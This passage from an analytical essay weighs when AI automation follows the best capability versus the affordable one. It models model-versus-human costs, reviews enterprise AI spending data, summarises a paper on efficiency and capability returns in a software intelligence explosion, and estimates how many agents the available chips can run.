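Each attempt costs *c*, checking it costs *v*, and *p* is the chance that it passes the check. Dividing by *p* accounts for retries, as it does in the cost of a correct answer. A share *e* of the accepted work is wrong, and each wrong result does damage worth *D*. *H* is the cost of having a person do the task, including the damage from that person's mistakes.

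The table applies this to two invented tasks: answering a routine customer-support request and checking a supply contract for dangerous clauses. A lawyer does the second for $300 and gets it badly wrong 1.5% of the time. On both tasks, 80% of the cheap model's attempts pass the check, and 4% of those that pass are wrong. For the costly model, the figures are 95% and 1%.

| | Support request | Contract |
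|---|---|---|
| One attempt, cheap model | $0.01 | $0.20 |
| One attempt, costly model | $0.50 | $10 |
| One check | $0.02 | $60 |
| Damage from an error | $5 | $20,000 |
| Full cost, cheap model | $0.24 | $875 |
| Full cost, costly model | $0.60 | $274 |
| Full cost, person | $4 | $600 |

Both models beat the person on support requests, and the cheaper one is the better buy. Only the expensive model qualifies for the contract, because the cheaper model's errors add $800 to the cost of every job, and making that model free would save only 25 cents.

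Rearranging the condition gives the most that an attempt can cost before the person becomes cheaper:

highest price = p × (H − e × D) − v

For the costly model, that is $3.73 on a support request and $320 on a contract.

### The argument for affordable capability

Automating a kind of work across the economy means doing it millions of times and paying for inference each time. A company that used AI to answer a million support requests a year at $5 each would spend $5 million on work its staff could do for $4 million. For routine work, the premise that automation follows the affordable capability is therefore hard to dispute. The premise is weaker where many people can reuse one result, such as a piece of software, because the company pays for the inference only once.

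The argument also depends on most tasks being cheap for people to do, since otherwise the highest acceptable price is far above what models cost. This premise is less well supported. The median task in GDPval, a collection of 1,320 work tasks from 44 occupations, takes four hours according to the task writers, so its human cost is closer to the contract's than to the support request's. But GDPval consists of substantial tasks, and a lot of office work involves much smaller ones.

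Finally, companies have to choose the cheapest system that is good enough. At first glance, the spending data suggest that they aren't doing so. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* puts companies' spending on using AI at $177 billion a year worldwide. Menlo is a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, so its market share figures call for some caution. *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), a Chinese news article on Menlo's survey of nearly 400 American decision-makers, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 69% of the money, up from 50% a year earlier. Open models' share of the tokens used by American companies rose from 11% to 19%, but their share of model spending fell from 6% to 4%.

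Open-model tokens cost an average of $0.13 per million, and closed-model tokens $0.70. The open price had fallen by about two-thirds in a year. The shares imply that the average closed price was roughly $0.75 a year earlier, so it hardly fell. Companies still bought about four-fifths of their tokens from closed models, at about five times the open price, which suggests many of them were paying for quality.

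Closed models include cheap ones, though, and $0.70 is a low average for a flagship. Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* reports that more than 85% of agents' tokens on the OpenRouter marketplace were cached, and that one consultancy's coding agents had 96% of their input cached. If 96% of all tokens were cached, 3% were fresh input and 1% were output, the average at GPT-6.2 Astra's list prices would be $1.02 per million, and it would be higher with less caching. The average closed-model token therefore probably comes from a model cheaper than a flagship, although negotiated discounts could also explain the difference.

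Spending by department fits the condition better. Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026) uses payment records from businesses that use the company's cards and expense software. In October 2026, engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department. Customer service and support accounted for 13.3%, up from 0.8% in June. Ramp considers support work a good candidate for cheaper and faster models, though it bases this on the nature of the work and not on a count of the models support teams bought. The spending pattern is still what one would expect if companies pay for the best models where labour is expensive and switch to cheap ones elsewhere.

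### When the price of inference hardly matters

For a lot of work, inference may be too cheap for its price to affect whether the work is automated. On METR's tasks, inference cost about 3% of what a human would. If that is typical, work stays unautomated because no model can do it well enough, or because companies can't fit the models into their work. Epoch AI similarly noted, when it estimated earlier that OpenAI could deploy about 7 million digital workers, that people can do many tasks that AI can't, however much inference compute it uses.

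Ramp's figures suggest that price is not the main obstacle to using more AI at ordinary companies. The median firm spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October. Even at a wage of $30 an hour, that is about half an hour of one employee's time, so the firm could easily pay more. The average price of a token fell 21% in a month while AI spending rose 1.65%, which implies that companies used almost 30% more tokens, if tokens made up most of the spending. Some of the price drop may also come from companies moving to cheaper models or using more cached text.

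A fivefold difference in price matters a great deal to the heaviest users. The top 1% of firms spent a median of $10,200 per employee per month, or about $122,000 a year, which is as much as many salaries. According to Ramp, 1% of businesses provide 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses, so most of that revenue comes from companies with good reason to care about price, even though most companies have little reason to.

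Integration is a separate obstacle. Big Technology's guide to enterprise AI cites a Gartner survey in which only 13% of chief information officers thought their organisations had got significant or transformational value from AI. Companies struggle to connect systems and train staff, and they face poor data, unreliable outputs and models that keep changing. Only a quarter of procurement leaders had redesigned roles because of AI.

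Much of this is a fixed cost, which adds

integration cost / number of tasks

to the left side of the condition. If it costs $200,000 to connect a model to a company's support system, that adds 20 cents to each request for a company with a million requests and $10 for one with 20,000. The second company should keep its staff at $4 a request even if inference is free. Fixed costs like these may help explain why spending is so concentrated, and cheaper tokens do little to reduce them.

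The objection is therefore right about much present-day work, but affordable capability still matters. When a reliable enough model first appears at $10 an attempt, a company with contracts to check can afford to use it at once. Automation of that work follows the best capability on sale, with a delay for integration but none for price. If the first model good enough for support requests costs $100 an attempt, companies have to wait until it costs less than $3.73. That takes about 15 months by the lag formula if prices fall 13-fold a year. Affordable capability is the better guide for cheap work in large volumes and for firms that already spend heavily, while for expensive work the two measures give nearly the same date.

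### AI research inside the laboratories

AI developers have a reason to pay for the best capability long before it is cheap. Suppose a company spends $20 billion a year on inference, and its research agents find a way to cut that by 1%, saving $200 million a year. Finding it a month sooner is worth about $17 million, so the company could pay an extra $1 million for the agents and still gain about $16 million. A better next model can be worth more, since every customer uses it. So the wages of the researchers the agents replace are a poor guide to what such a company will spend.

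*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026), by Karthik Tadepalli of GovAI, examines whether this spending could become self-reinforcing. Tadepalli asks what a software intelligence explosion would require. In such an explosion, AI progress keeps accelerating even though the number of chips and human researchers stays the same.

Tadepalli separates two ways that better AI speeds up AI research. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is the research output per unit of inference compute on tasks that AI can already do. The boundary is unusual because writing better code at the same cost counts as a gain in efficiency rather than capability. He treats quality and quantity as interchangeable within a task but not across research as a whole, since that would mean enough first-year students could replace an outstanding researcher.

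In his model, an explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. The different research tasks complement each other, so a shortage of one kind of work limits total output. If only efficiency improves, automated work becomes plentiful, but the tasks that still need people limit progress. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of task, but the same chips have to cover all of them, so the total amount of automated labour doesn't increase.

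"Fast enough" means that each doubling of cumulative research effort has to bring more than one doubling on each side. For efficiency, the calculation is short:

efficiency returns = growth of efficiency / growth of research staff = 0.92 / 0.86 ≈ 1.07

The growth rates are yearly and in natural logarithms, so efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and staff at the leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. A result above 1 passes the test, so 1.07 passes narrowly.

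The other side needs an estimate of how quickly AI is taking over research tasks, which nobody measures directly. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon and assumes that AI can do every task shorter than its horizon:

capability returns = (k × s × growth of horizon) / ((1 − σ) × growth of research staff)

= (1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / (0.39 × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

The parameter *k* describes how work is spread over tasks of different lengths. At *k* = 1.31, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The parameter *s* is the share of horizon growth that comes from better software rather than more training compute, and σ, set at 0.61, describes how easily one research task can substitute for another.

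To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli drew all the inputs at random from plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of draws. He warns that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges and on the model being right. He is more confident that efficiency is the likelier bottleneck, because it had the lower returns in 80% of draws.

Efficiency growth is also the most important input. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. Half the weight in the 0.92 figure comes from the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms cut the price of a fixed GPQA score about threefold a year, and the rest comes from three estimates based on training. Using the price estimate alone would raise efficiency returns to about 1.4, while using the lowest training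 estimate would cut them to 0.1. The price estimate applies only to the best-value open models.

Roodman's faster price declines would raise efficiency returns to about 2.5, after subtracting hardware's contribution. That is probably too high for this purpose, because thinner profit margins and extra spending on training can lower prices without giving a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips more automated researchers.

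The capability estimate also rests on little data, since *k* comes from just 15 METR tasks longer than four hours. Including tasks down to one hour gives a *k* of 0.52 and lowers capability returns to about 1.4, which is still above 1 but not comfortably. More seriously, Tadepalli leaves out the computing that laboratories need for experiments, which he describes as one of the biggest potential bottlenecks. He also leaves out the possibility that AI becomes better than any person at choosing research directions, which could make an explosion more likely than his model suggests.

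If the model is roughly right, AI research is only a partial exception to the argument for affordable capability. A developer will pay a high price for the first system that can do a new research task, because even one success can be valuable. But a feedback loop also needs a large amount of automated labour from the same chips, so it depends on how quickly the new ability gets cheaper to run. Tadepalli concludes that a government that wants to slow AI progress could target efficiency first. At his central estimate, lowering efficiency returns by about 6% would be enough to rule out an explosion in the model. Such a policy would also slow the price falls that let ordinary users afford AI.

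### How many agents the chips can run

Even a developer with unlimited money can't run more agents than its chips allow:

number of agents = total inference compute / compute used by each agent

Costlier runs therefore mean fewer agents at once, in wide automation as well as in research, before anyone considers price.

*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents could run on the AI chips produced from 2025 to 2027. The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits chip production, so Li and Bye used forecasts of memory shipments to work out how many Nvidia GB300 processors, or their equivalent, manufacturers could build, then multiplied that by the number of agents each processor can run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* gives the result as 33 to 171 million agents using frontier models.

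Agents can work 168 hours a week, so Li and Bye equate those running the best model to between 140 and 700 million full-time employees by hours alone. The same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper open model, which is 11 to 58 times as many agents as on the best model. When chips are scarce, the number of agents therefore depends heavily on whether they run the best model or an affordable one.

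These totals assume that every chip runs agents around the clock. Li and Bye's revenue calculation assumes instead that 20% of the computing goes to paying customers. On that basis, frontier models could supply the hours of roughly 30 to 140 million full-time workers. The United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers. If each task took ten parallel attempts, the supply would fall to between 3 and 14 million workers. There would then be too little compute for wide automation by the methods that set some of the records, however much customers were willing to pay.

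The supply of inference capacity is growing quickly. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimates that all the AI chips sold up to mid-2026 could handle 4.6 times as many agent requests as those sold up to a year earlier. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian article on the estimate, gives a 90% interval from 4.2 to 5.1 and reports that on one large model, a GB300 processed only about half as much as the index behind the estimate predicted. Epoch AI expects growth to slow, because the move to Nvidia's current generation raised capacity per processor eightfold and the next will raise it only about 2.2-fold.

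The number of agents running on the top model can grow only if computing capacity grows faster than the computing each agent needs. If computing per task rose 3- to 18-fold a year, as the cost of running the record-holder did in the MIT data, a 4.6-fold increase in capacity would allow 1.5 times as many copies of the newest record-holder at the low end and only a quarter as many at the high end. This is a rough guide at best, because the MIT costs come from benchmarks and are based on dollar prices. Still, it shows that rapid growth in chips doesn't guarantee more copies of the best system.

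According to Epoch AI, demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. In a shortage, computing power would probably go to those who gain most from it, such as AI developers and engineering teams, leaving low-value work to cheaper models or to people.

A glut of computing is also possible. Selling a fifth of the projected computing at late-2026 prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion a year, according to Li and Bye, whereas the leading developers' revenue would reach about $1 trillion by the end of 2027 if it kept to its recent trend. Even $2.6 trillion is a sixth of the $15.7 trillion that American employers paid in total compensation in 2025. Unless demand grows extremely fast, prices will probably have to fall to keep the chips in use, which would make good models affordable for more work.

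### Forecasting two dates

A forecast that AI "will be able to" do some job by 2028 leaves out the cost, so it could mean one success by an expensive internal system or a product that any company can use. A forecaster should give both the date when any system first does the task at a stated success rate and the date when a system on sale does it at that rate for a stated cost.

Suppose a week-long programming job costs $4,800 when a person does it, and a forecaster expects the first system that can do it reliably in June 2028, at $12,000 a job. If the forecaster sets the affordable limit at a quarter of the human cost, or $1,200, the price has to fall tenfold. That takes about 11 months at Roodman's average rate and about 17 months if prices fall fivefold a year, so the system would become affordable between May and November 2029. If the first system cost only $1,000 a job and its developer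 sold it immediately, it would be affordable as soon as it was capable.

The cost should include retries and checking. The forecaster should also say whether the first date covers unreleased systems, because outsiders may learn of those only months later.

The date when AI first succeeds at a task is more useful for judging when it could speed up research inside a laboratory. The date when that success becomes affordable is more useful for judging when companies could automate a job widely, after adding time for integration. Giving both dates also makes disagreements easier to settle, because two people whose forecasts are three years apart may expect the same first success and disagree only about how quickly its cost will fall.
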